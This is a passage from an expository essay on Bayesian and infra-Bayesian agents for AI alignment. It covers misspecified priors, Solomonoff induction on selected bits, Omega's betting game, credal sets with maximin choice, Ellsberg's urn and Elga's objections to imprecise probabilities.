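The next run is twice as long and contains no heads. At the end of the runs of tails, the probability of tails is slightly lower, at 0.6, 0.647 and 0.662 for the first three, and also approaches 2/3. So at the end of every run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that never appears in the next one. It keeps favouring the wrong outcome for about the first third of the new run, so each correction takes about twice as long as the one before.

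How much this matters depends on when the agent has to act. Suppose it can bet on each flip, gaining 1.1 for a win and losing 1 for a loss, as in the advisor game. If it always bets on the outcome it considers more likely, it wins about two thirds of its bets and earns an average of about 0.4 per flip. But if it can bet only on the first flip of each new run, it loses every bet, even though it expects to gain between 0.26 and 0.4 each time.

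### Odd and even bits

A Bayesian agent may fail to learn even the simple parts of a world whose other parts are too complex for it. Kosoy's standard example is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent can represent. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asks what would go wrong if the agent spread its probability over the possibilities for the odd bits. Kosoy answers that if the odd bits behave in a way that the prior doesn't capture, the agent may also fail to learn the rule for the even bits.

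A Bayesian agent can fail to learn a simple pattern when the rest of the data is too complex for its hypotheses. Suppose every even bit is 0, and the odd bits are half ones and half zeros in a pattern too complex for the agent. The agent starts with equal weight on two hypotheses. Under the first, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.05. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. On average, four bits of the sequence include two 0s in even positions, and a 1 and a 0 in odd positions. The first hypothesis gives four such bits probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the second gives them $(1/2)^4 = 0.0625$. After 200 bits, the first hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the second. The agent has seen a hundred even zeros in a row and still gives the next even bit a probability of about one half of being 0.

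The first hypothesis loses because it combines a perfect rule for the even bits with a bad guess about the odd ones. Adding a third hypothesis, under which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses, fixes this. It gives the same four bits a probability of 0.25, so it soon gets most of the weight. If a fixed but very complicated procedure generates the odd bits, the third hypothesis is false, but it still predicts the even bits correctly.

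Kosoy's claim therefore holds for only some priors. In a product prior, which pairs every rule for the even bits with every model of the odd bits and multiplies their weights, the odd bits don't affect how the rules for the even bits compare. The agent fails when its prior lacks a hypothesis that pairs the right rule with a tolerable model of everything else. But designers can build the product prior only if they know in advance which bits will follow a rule.

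### What a universal prior can learn

Solomonoff induction is the broadest prior of this kind. It predicts with a weighted mixture of everything a program could generate, and gives shorter programs more weight. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff induction would learn a computable rule that fixes some of the bits when the others are arbitrary. Their test case was a sequence in which each bit in an even position repeats the bit before it.

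The answer depends on whether the predictor rescales its probabilities, which usually makes no difference. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. If the predictor rescales them to add up to 1, it learns every such rule, and its probability for the correct bit tends to 1 wherever the rule applies. Without rescaling, the probability of the repeated bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often on some sequences, with the missing probability assigned to the possibility that the sequence ends.

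Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, note that the positive result relied on a theorem that Lattimore and colleagues cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version, and give a different proof that also bounds the predictor's errors (the probabilities it gives to the wrong bit). If a program of $k$ bits generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most about $0.69k$. If a rule of $k$ bits fixes only some of the sequence, the sum of the errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, but the sum of their squares stays below a constant times $k^4 2^{2k}$. For $k = 20$, ignoring constants, the bound on the sum of errors in the first case is about 14, and the bound on the sum of squares in the second is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the second bound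 has to be exponential. They prove a polynomial bound for classification, where the inputs are arbitrary and a program with a known time limit computes each label. The advisor game has much the same form, with arbitrary questions and a rule that determines the answers.

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so its performance doesn't show that irregular bits are harmless to predictors we can run. A related result suggests why computability matters here.

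*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

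Write $\xi$ for the predictor, and let $\nu$ be a hypothesis that follows the simple rule on the even bits and copies $\xi$'s own probabilities on the odd ones. Because $\nu$ is in the class with some weight $w$, $\xi$ gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. On the odd bits the two agree exactly, so those bits cancel. If the sequence obeys the rule, $\nu$ gives every even bit probability 1, and what remains is

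$$\prod_{\text{even } t} \frac{1}{\xi(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w}.$$

If $w = 2^{-20}$, the predictor gives a probability of one half or less to at most 20 even bits, whatever the odd bits are. Kusum extends the argument to rules that only restrict the probability of the next bit to a range. For the reflective predictor, this also settles a question that Lattimore and colleagues left open about rules that hold with some probability. The question remains open for Solomonoff's predictor.

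An ordinary agent can't include $\nu$ among its hypotheses, because evaluating $\nu$ means computing the agent's own predictions. Irreflexivity therefore excludes the hypothesis the argument depends on. Reflective oracles avoid this problem, but no program can compute one. Kosoy also calls them fragile as a way for several agents to model one another, because the agents would have to agree beforehand on the oracle and the type of prior.

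For a rule as simple as this one there is a cheaper way out. Suppose the agent lets hypotheses stay silent about some bits, and treats a silent hypothesis as agreeing with its own prediction, whatever that turns out to be. Then the silent hypotheses drop out of the average, and the probability of the next bit being $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{\sum_{\text{not silent}} w_i\, \mu_i(b)}{\sum_{\text{not silent}} w_i},$$

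where $w_i$ is the current weight of hypothesis $i$ and $\mu_i(b)$ the probability it gives to $b$. The agent can compute this without running itself, provided at least one hypothesis makes a prediction for each bit. The bound above still applies. However, a hypothesis that is silent about the odd bits isn't a probability distribution over sequences, so the agent has already left the Bayesian framework.

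### Betting against Omega

An environment that contains a predictor can cause worse problems than the irregular odd-numbered bits in Kosoy's example, because what happens may depend on the agent's own mistakes. The betting game in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* is an example.

Bob, a Bayesian, faces two yes/no questions, A and B. He gives each answer a probability of one half and treats the two questions as independent. Omega chooses which question to ask. Bob may bet yes, bet no or decline. If he bets, he wins 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. He calculates that the expected value of a bet is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he bets.

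But Omega predicts the answers and Bob's bets well, and for simplicity suppose it does so perfectly. Say Bob would bet yes on either question. There are four equally likely combinations of answers, and only when both are yes is there no question that Bob would get wrong. In the other three cases Omega asks him one that he would. Bob therefore wins with probability 1/4, and his expected payoff is

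$$\tfrac14 \times 1.1 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

The same holds for any other pair of bets. If Omega had three such questions to choose from, Bob would win one time in eight and lose an average of 0.7375 a round.

The post calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The term is a little strong for a single round, since Bob wins a quarter of the time. Over a hundred rounds, though, he would need 48 wins to break even and can expect 25, so he is almost certain to lose overall.

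Bob can't avoid losing by thinking harder about which questions Omega tends to ask. Whatever he believes about this, once he hears the question he assigns some probability $q$ to the answer being yes. Either $q$ or $1-q$ is at least one half, so one of the two bets looks worth at least 0.05 to him. If he suspects that Omega picks questions whose answer is no, he bets no, but Omega has foreseen this and picked a question whose answer is yes.

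The assumption that does the damage is that the right answer to the question in front of him doesn't depend on how he bets. It's a very natural assumption, and for arithmetic it is true. Bob's bet changes no facts about A or B. But his way of betting does affect which of the two he hears, and his model has no place for this. (Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about a predictor, turns on a similar dependence.)

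Bob could drop the assumption and adopt the hypothesis that he will lose three times in four whichever way he bets. In a repeated game this predicts his payoffs well and leads him to decline, so a Bayesian doesn't have to lose to Omega. But Bob now has to believe that betting yes on a question tends to make the answer no, which the post describes as an odd causal structure. That belief would mislead him elsewhere. If a friend offered the same bet on a question drawn at random, he ought to accept, so he would need one set of beliefs about arithmetic for Omega and another for his friend. Gelb's infra-Bayesian agent, Ingrid, keeps the ordinary causal assumption and still declines Omega's bet, because she judges each bet by its worst case.

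### Learning without simulating

In the network example, a single easy query reveals which of two infeasible functions is at work. The reader who proposed it concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the hypothesis class as a whole, not on the complexity of its individual members. If so, irreflexivity alone doesn't prevent learning.

The reply is that this is true but doesn't help with the real universe. There, an agent would need a class that designers can specify, that it can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Designers use learning algorithms because they don't know most of what the agent will need to know, or can't write it all down. The class therefore has to be broad and mostly uninformative, unlike a list of two known functions.

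Even after identifying the function as the size of the largest fully connected group, the learner has no feasible way to compute it for a large, tangled network. The example is also limited because the learner could choose an easy query, whereas in Omega's game, Omega chooses the question.

### Guarantees that survive misspecification

A Bayesian agent with a wrong prior still has some guarantees. The inequality Kusum uses holds for any Bayesian mixture on any sequence. If a hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the agent's total log loss (the sum of $-\ln$ of the probabilities it gave to what happened) exceeds that hypothesis's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. With Laplace's rule, the agent's loss over $N$ flips exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most $\ln(N+1)$, or about 14 for a million flips, even if the flips come in runs of doubling length. But no fixed bias predicts those runs well, and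 the agent can still be wrong on exactly the flips it has to bet on, because the inequality only bounds its total loss.

Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is, in a certain sense, calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the fraction of those predictions that come true approaches that range. The proof again requires the oracle.

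More is possible in an ergodic environment, which Kosoy described on AXRP as roughly one where everything converges to a stationary probability distribution. Each hypothesis's average log loss then converges too, and the agent comes to favour the hypothesis with the lowest. This is why Laplace's rule settles at one half for alternating flips. In the doubling runs, the frequency of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever, so the rule never settles. Kosoy considers ergodicity much too strong an assumption because in physics it corresponds to thermodynamic equilibrium, and she says everything interesting happens before that. Even where the assumption holds, the hypothesis that predicts best on average may recommend the wrong action, as it did for the agent that became certain its advisor was right 40% of the time when the true figure was 60%.

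Guarantees about actions are weaker still. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers an agent with a good action and a bad one, whose loss is always 1 higher. All the agent's hypotheses are bandits, in which each observation depends only on the action just taken. The agent takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate, then switches permanently to the good one. Under any bandit, the first $n$ observations alternate with probability at most $2^{1-n}$, so the expected number of bad actions, and hence the expected total regret, is at most 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 3. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, which is not a bandit, the agent takes the bad action forever.

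The Bayes-optimal policy avoids this particular mistake if the agent knows that its actions don't influence the observations and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the agent never takes an action that is worse than some other action no matter what it observes.

The guarantee fails once the agent thinks its actions might matter. In the post's example, they have no effect on the observations, which are sometimes pleasant and sometimes unpleasant. The observations happen to spell out, in Morse code, a promise that a long pleasant stretch will follow if the agent takes the bad action until a certain round. The agent complies, but the pleasant stretch doesn't follow, and a new message contains an apology and another promise. The agent complies again if its prior gives a fair amount of weight to each hypothesis on which a promise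 with a particular date is kept, and hardly any to other explanations of the Morse code. It stops only when the promised rewards are too far off to be worth much, by which time it has wasted a substantial part of its effective lifetime. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, and it could have learned any of them had it been true. The post suggests that an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior would be harder to fool, but leaves open whether it would learn to ignore the messages.

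## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. This allows a hypothesis to fix the even bits of a sequence and leave the odd bits unspecified, which a single distribution can't do. The set for that hypothesis contains every distribution that matches it on the even bits. The agents judge a policy by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set.

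### One uncertain event

Suppose an agent can't settle on a single probability that the next bit will be 1, but is confident that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45, an interval Kosoy uses as an example in her first interview with Filan. This lack of a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent's belief is the set of all distributions where the probability of a 1 is in that interval.

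Such a set is called a credal set, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi. A credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary (here 0.3 and 0.45), so there is always a worst case. It is also convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it contains every weighted average of them. An agent that thought the probability was either 0.3 or 0.45 would include everything in between, because somebody might have chosen between the two by tossing a coin, fair or biased.

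Write $C$ for the credal set and $f$ for a payoff. The lower expectation of $f$ is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it:

$$\underline{E}_C[f] = \min_{P \in C} E_P[f].$$

The usual bet wins 1.1 or loses 1. If $p$ is the probability of a 1, betting on 1 has an expected payoff of $2.1p - 1$, which is lowest at $p = 0.3$, at −0.37. Betting on 0 has an expected payoff of $1.1 - 2.1p$, which is lowest at $p = 0.45$, at 0.155. Declining pays 0. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is greatest, so it bets on 0.

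If the interval widens to run from 0.3 to 0.6, the lower expectation of betting on 0 falls to −0.16, and the agent declines both bets. A Bayesian never declines both, because under any single probability at least one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.05. The maximin agent declines both whenever its interval extends below 0.476 and above 0.524.

Lower expectations don't add up the way ordinary ones do. With the wider interval the two bets have lower expectations of −0.37 and −0.16, yet an agent that took both would win one, lose the other and gain 0.1 for certain. The distribution that is worst for one bet is best for the other, so each protects against the other's worst case. An agent that uses the maximin rule therefore has to compare whole policies. If $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of environments and $U$ is the total reward, it chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

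$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{E}}\ E_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

The maximin agent acts as if an adversary will read its policy and then pick the environment. Infra-Bayesians call this adversary Murphy, but the name is only a way of describing the minimum, and the agent needn't believe that Murphy exists. Murphy chooses a distribution from the set, not an outcome, so if the set contains only a fair coin, the agent takes the bet at 1.1 to 1 like any Bayesian, although it may lose.

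### Even bits without odd bits

Two bits can form four sequences, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The hypothesis "the second bit is 0" is the set of distributions that give 01 and 11 probability zero. The set includes every way of dividing the probability between 00 and 10.

For an infinite sequence, "every even bit is zero" becomes

$$C_{\text{even}} = \{P : P(x_2 = x_4 = x_6 = \dots = 0) = 1\}.$$

The set is convex, because if two distributions assign probability 1 to an event, so does any average of them. The odd bits are fair coin tosses in some of its members, all ones in others, and too complex for the agent to compute in others. Kosoy points out that they may even be uncomputable, for example if each odd bit records whether some program ever stops.

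A bet that the next even bit is 0 wins under every member of the set, so its lower expectation is 1.1. A bet either way on an odd bit has a lower expectation of −1, because the set contains a distribution that is certain of the opposite. The agent therefore bets on the even bits and does not bet on the odd ones. The Bayesian agent's hypothesis with the same rule failed because it also predicted the odd bits, which $C_{\text{even}}$ does not do.

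The agent doesn't have to list the members of the set, most of which it couldn't compute. In this example it only has to check whether the rule settles the bet. For more complicated hypotheses, the minimum may itself be hard to compute.

### How Ingrid declines Omega's bet

In Omega's game, Ingrid agrees with Bob, the Bayesian, that the answers to questions A and B are independent and each equally likely to be yes or no. But she has a credal set rather than a single distribution over how Omega chooses the question. For each of the four combinations of answers, the set allows any probability from 0 to 1 that Omega asks A. It therefore contains every distribution that Bob could hold, given his views on A and B.

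Suppose she plans to bet yes on whichever question Omega asks. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the worst member of the set for this plan, in which Omega asks B if only A's answer is yes, and A if only B's answer is yes. She then wins only when both answers are yes, so the lower expectation is −0.475, the same as Bob's average result.

The other three ways of betting on both questions give the same result. Betting on A and declining B is slightly worse, at −0.5, because Omega can ask A whenever Ingrid's bet on A would lose and B whenever it would win. Declining both gives 0 under every member of the set, so Ingrid declines both.

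This assumes that Omega can predict what Ingrid will do. If she chose between yes and no each round by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, for a guaranteed expected payoff of 0.05. Infra-Bayesian theory usually deals with this by allowing agents only deterministic policies and treating the coin as part of the environment. Whether anyone can predict the coin then becomes part of the agent's hypotheses, and if Ingrid's set includes one in which Omega can, she still declines.

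Unlike Bob, Ingrid can decline Omega's bet and accept a friend's without changing her beliefs about A and B. The friend draws the question at random, so Ingrid uses a smaller set of probabilities, in which the choice of question doesn't depend on the answers. Every bet is then worth 0.05.

But her caution would also make her decline if Omega were kind and picked questions she would get right, even though betting would then earn her 0.575 a round.

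### A prior over credal sets

An agent that is unsure whether it faces Omega or a friend can give each hypothesis a weight, as a Bayesian would. To evaluate a policy, it finds the policy's lower expectation under each hypothesis and takes the weighted average.

Let Ingrid give weight $w$ to the hypothesis that Omega chooses the question however it likes, and $1-w$ to the hypothesis that someone draws it at random. Betting yes on both questions is then worth

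$$-0.475\,w + 0.05\,(1-w) = 0.05 - 0.525\,w,$$

which is positive if $w$ is below about 0.095. So Ingrid takes the bet if she gives less than 9.5% weight to the hypothesis that leaves Omega free. The worst case counts only in proportion to the weight of the hypothesis it belongs to.

Kosoy notes that the agent can equally well merge all its hypotheses into one credal set. Pick one distribution $P_i$ from each set $C_i$, average them using the prior weights $w_i$, and collect the results of every possible pick into a set $C$. Then

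$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[f] \;=\; \min_{P_1 \in C_1,\, P_2 \in C_2, \dots}\ \sum_i w_i\, E_{P_i}[f] \;=\; \sum_i w_i \min_{P_i \in C_i} E_{P_i}[f].$$

The first step holds because the expected value under an average of distributions is the average of their expected values. The second holds because the picks are independent, so the sum is smallest when each term is as small as possible.

Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of an event between 0.3 and 0.45, another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9, and the two have equal weight. Averaging the endpoints gives a combined set that runs from 0.45 to 0.675. A bet that stakes 1 and returns 2.1 if the event happens has a lower expectation of −0.37 under the first hypothesis and 0.26 under the second. The average of these is −0.055, which matches the lower expectation under the combined set, 2.1 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.055. An agent that did not weight the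 hypotheses would need the whole range from 0.3 to 0.9, and its lower expectation would be −0.37.

The weight on a hypothesis is probably best read as how much its worst case should count when the agent picks a policy. This differs slightly from a Bayesian's weight, which is the probability that the hypothesis is the one true description. The weights here can't be such probabilities, because "every even bit is zero" and "every bit is zero" can both be true.

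In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asks Kosoy why an agent that averages over hypotheses doesn't also average over the distributions inside each one. Her main answer is that any such average is a single distribution, so the agent would be a Bayesian again, with only a Bayesian's guarantees. She also mentions the technical difficulty that nobody quite knows what averaging over an infinite-dimensional set would mean.

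If Ingrid replaced her set with an even average over all the ways Omega might choose, then for every combination of answers Omega would be equally likely to ask A or B. The question would carry no information about its answer, each bet would look worth 0.05, and she would lose along with Bob. In Filan's example, an agent treats the odd bits of a sequence as fair coin tosses, but a third of them are ones. The agent's distribution gives that long-run frequency probability zero, whereas the credal set that leaves the odd bits open allows for it.

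### The basic guarantee

Suppose a policy has lower expectation $v$ under a credal set $C$, and the true distribution $P^*$ belongs to $C$. Then the policy's true expected payoff is at least $v$, since

$$E_{P^*}[f] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} E_P[f] \;=\; v.$$

This follows because a minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any of its members. The maximin policy maximizes $v$, so it gives the best guarantee available to an agent that knows only that the truth is in $C$. Choosing by the best case would give no such guarantee, because the agent could be right about the set and still get much less than it expected.

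The guarantee still needs an assumption, but a much weaker one than realizability in the Bayesian sense, because the agent doesn't have to be able to describe $P^*$. The agent can make the assumption safer by enlarging the set. For example, $C_{\text{even}}$ excludes the truth if a single even bit is ever 1. A weaker hypothesis is that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before. Allowing these exceptions reduces the lower expectation of a bet on an even bit only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.079. In the limiting case, the set of all distributions certainly contains the truth, but it guarantees only that the agent won't do worse than its policy's worst possible outcome.

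With a prior over several sets, the truth may lie in one of the sets without lying in the combined set. If Ingrid gives Omega a weight of 5%, she bets and values the bet at about 0.024. If she is playing against Omega, she loses 0.475 a round, at least until she learns better, and whether infra-Bayesian agents learn is a separate question.

### Where the idea came from

Kosoy told Filan that she took the convex sets from imprecise probability, a field that decision theorists and economists had already developed. She said she had probably only heard of the general idea when she started. The main things she and Appel claim as new are the connection with reinforcement learning, including regret bounds, and a more general kind of set that allows consistent updating.

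Philosophers came to imprecise probabilities for a different reason. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) illustrates it with an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste looks arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Levi and the statistician Peter Walley both held that a precise probability judgement would be unwarranted in such cases. Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, helped to establish the field's name. Levi also distinguished a person who has an exact degree of belief but can't identify it by introspection from one who has no exact degree of belief, and thought the second case was the interesting one.

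Daniel Ellsberg's urn example, from 1961, connects these beliefs to choices. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. The maximin rule fits both because it compares the bets by their worst cases. Red has probability 1/3 and blue has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so for a prize of 1, the worst-case expected winnings are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

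The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some experiments found these preferences to be rarer than people had assumed, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain them differently. On their account, people are used to strangers offering bets only when the stranger has an advantage, so they are suspicious of the urn too. Ingrid thinks about Omega in much the same way.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms exactly when the agent ranks its options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Most of the axioms are standard, such as that the agent can rank any two options and that its ranking is transitive. The standard theory also requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better. Gilboa and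 Schmeidler require this only if the third option has a fixed payoff. They add an axiom that if an agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The weaker requirement matters, for example, when the probability of an event is only known to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A bet on the event and a bet against it both have a lower expectation of −0.055, so the agent is indifferent between them. Taking half of each bet pays 0.05 for certain, so the agent strictly prefers this mixture. The standard axiom would require it to be indifferent among all three.

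### Belief and choice

Two claims are easy to run together here. One is that an agent's opinion should sometimes be a set of distributions. The other is that an agent should act on the worst case. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, and Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares half a dozen rules for acting on the same sets. (The maximin rule appears there as Γ-maximin.)

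*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes one alternative, maximality, under which an agent prefers one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The agent may choose any option as long as it doesn't prefer another one to it. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, none of the three options has a higher expected value than another throughout the range, so the agent may bet either way or decline. Maximality would therefore allow Ingrid to decline Omega's game, but also to bet and lose.

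Levi's own rule is worse for Ingrid. It permits an option only if some distribution in the set makes it the best one, and its further conditions can only rule out more options. Under any fixed distribution, one of the two bets on the question she hears is worth at least 0.05, so declining is never best. Levi's rule would therefore forbid declining, which is the only choice that protects her from Omega. So Ingrid needs the maximin rule as well as the credal set.

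### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that imprecise credences are irrational because no acceptable rule tells an agent how to act on them. His argument uses two bets on a proposition $H$, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses \$10 if $H$ is true and wins \$15 otherwise. Bet B wins \$15 if $H$ is true and loses \$10 otherwise. Somebody offers the agent Bet A and then immediately offers Bet B. The agent knows this in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing in between. Anyone who takes both bets gains \$5 for certain, so Elga thinks refusing both is irrational.

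Suppose the agent's probability for $H$ is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The lower expectations are −\$5 for A and −\$7.50 for B, so an agent that considers each bet separately refuses both. Many rules in the literature allow this, and Elga rejects them for it. He also rejects rules that pick a number from the interval, such as its midpoint. An agent using the midpoint would put a value of exactly \$45 on a ticket that pays \$100 if $H$ is true, but it is odd that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price.

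That leaves rules under which refusing A changes how the agent should treat B. Refusing A might narrow the interval, say to between 0.6 and 0.8, but then putting on a rain poncho would have to make a person more confident of rain. Or the agent might plan to accept B, or count the two refusals as irrational together. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who may be offered B after refusing A, or B alone. Her possible gains and losses from B are the same in both cases, and she cares only about money, so rationality can't demand different things of her.

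Elga originally listed maximin among the bad rules. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws that charge and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. A maximin agent that looks ahead sees that if it accepts A, it will accept B as well, because the two together guarantee \$5 while A alone might lose money. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too and end up with nothing, so it accepts both. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance reaches the same choice more directly, since accepting both has a lower expectation of \$5 and the other three policies have lower expectations of −\$5, −\$7.50 and 0. Sally's case doesn't count against this reasoning either, because once she has refused A, maximin requires her to refuse B, just as it would if nobody had offered her A.

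A remaining problem, which Elga mentions, is that a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Whether it does depends on how it updates. It can happen when the agent expects to reconsider its choice after updating. An agent that commits to a whole policy has no reason to pay, provided nobody reacts to what it knows, because it can always pick a policy that ignores the information.

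Bradley and Steele contest the argument itself in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014). They hold that it assumes too much about what rationality requires of a sequence of choices, and that an agent with imprecise credences can choose reasonably.

Even if Elga were right about belief, his conclusion would do little to undermine infra-Bayesianism, because it is about perfectly rational agents. He says he isn't discussing limits on computing power, whereas Kosoy's agents use sets because they can't compute the right distribution. Elga also allows that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory may describe how a non-ideal agent should act on its imprecise probabilities, and says his arguments are no objection to the theory on that reading.

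### Is the rule too pessimistic?

An obvious objection to worst-case planning is that the worst case is always terrible. A person might have a stroke or be hit by a meteor in the next minute, but it would be foolish to plan the day around either possibility.

Some of this worry disappears because the minimum is over expected values. If a hypothesis caps the chance of a stroke in the next minute at one in a million, the worst case is a one-in-a-million chance of a stroke. The prior removes more of the worry. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a demon will reduce the agent's payoff to zero whatever the agent does. That hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

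Hypotheses under which the agent can reduce the danger still affect its choice, much as they would for a Bayesian. Suppose a precaution lowers utility by 1 and prevents a loss of 100 that happens only if some unknown process is hostile. If the agent gives weight $w$ to a hypothesis that allows for hostility and the rest to one that rules it out, it should take the precaution when $w$ is above 1%. If it puts both possibilities in a single credal set, it always takes the precaution. If the demon were in the same set as everything else, every policy would have a lower expectation of zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

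How cautious the agent is depends on which uncertainties its designers put inside the sets and which they express as weights. The general theory doesn't tell them how to divide the uncertainties between the two. A good rule of thumb might be to put something inside a set only if the agent can't learn it, but it is hard to know in advance what the agent can learn.

The pessimism also differs from ordinary human risk aversion. People with a vague hunch tend to bet a little, but an agent that has a single credal set and can choose its stake will bet either as much as it can or nothing, because doubling the stakes of a bet doubles its lower expectation. But the worst-case rule is exactly right when the environment really is an opponent. Kosoy observes that infra-Bayesian agents trivially play zero-sum games optimally, because they treat every environment as a zero-sum game.

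A subtler objection is that worst-case choice can stop an agent from improving a situation that is already worse than chance. Suppose a faulty machine answers a multiple-choice test with five options per question and gets 10% right. Blind guessing would get 20%, so almost any interference with the machine ought to help. But if the agent's hypothesis allows interference to have any effect at all, the worst case of interfering is a score of zero, so the agent leaves the machine alone. More generally, disturbing a very bad situation often improves it, but an agent that expects the worst from every disturbance can't take advantage of that.

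If the agent knows that rewiring the machine would make it guess at random, its credal set reflects this and the agent goes ahead. If it isn't sure, it can give weight $w$ to the hypothesis that anything might happen and $1-w$ to the hypothesis of random guessing. Rewiring then has a value of $0.2(1-w)$, which is more than 0.1 as long as $w$ is below one half. The complaint therefore applies only to agents that give little or no weight to a hypothesis under which the disturbance doesn't depend on the right answers. Such a hypothesis is natural to include, though a designer could overlook it.

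## Updating a set of probabilities without reversing the plan

The maximin agents described so far choose a whole policy before anything happens and then follow it. In most environments this takes far too much computation, because a policy has to cover every possible history. A Bayesian agent can instead update on what it observes and plan only for the situation it is in.

Waiting is safe for a Bayesian because its expected payoff splits into separate parts. Suppose the agent will learn whether some event $L$ has happened. Let $f$ be its payoff if $L$ happens and $g$ its payoff if $L$ doesn't. Before the news, its expected payoff is

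$$P(L)\,E[f \mid L] + P(\text{not } L)\,E[g \mid \text{not } L].$$

Once the agent knows that $L$ has happened, its actions can change only $f$, so the second term is the same whatever it does. The plan that looked best before the agent learned $L$ therefore still looks best afterward. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency.

A lower expectation doesn't split in this way, because the distribution that is worst for the whole plan need not be the worst for either part of it.

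### Ellsberg's urn with an announcement

This example again uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. Someone draws a marble, and the agent already has a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent is told so and can then choose a red ticket or a blue one, which pays 1 if the marble has that colour.

Planning to choose red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", whose lower expectation is 1/3. Planning to choose blue amounts to betting on "blue or yellow", whose lower expectation is 2/3, so the agent plans to choose blue.

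Then the agent hears "not yellow". The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it separately. If $k$ of the marbles are blue, the probability of red becomes $30/(30+k)$, which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The red ticket's lower expectation is now 1/3 and the blue ticket's is 0, so the agent chooses red. This reverses its plan, even though the plan already allowed for this news. An agent that always does this in effect follows a policy that guarantees 1/3 when it could have guaranteed 2/3.

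If it foresaw the reversal, it would give up as much as 1/3 to choose its ticket before the announcement. Elga mentions this willingness to pay to avoid information.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that the best policy under the maximin rule often hedges, so that the agent does tolerably well in every branch. After a naive update, the agent no longer considers the other branches, so it loses its reason to hedge. In the urn, every marble that isn't blue or red is yellow, so the blue and yellow tickets protect against each other's worst case. After the announcement, the yellow ticket is worthless and the updated credal set contains no information about it.

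### When learning widens the interval

The probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the announcement and can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1 afterwards. This widening is called dilation. In the urn example it happens only if the marble isn't yellow, but in some other cases it happens whatever the agent learns.

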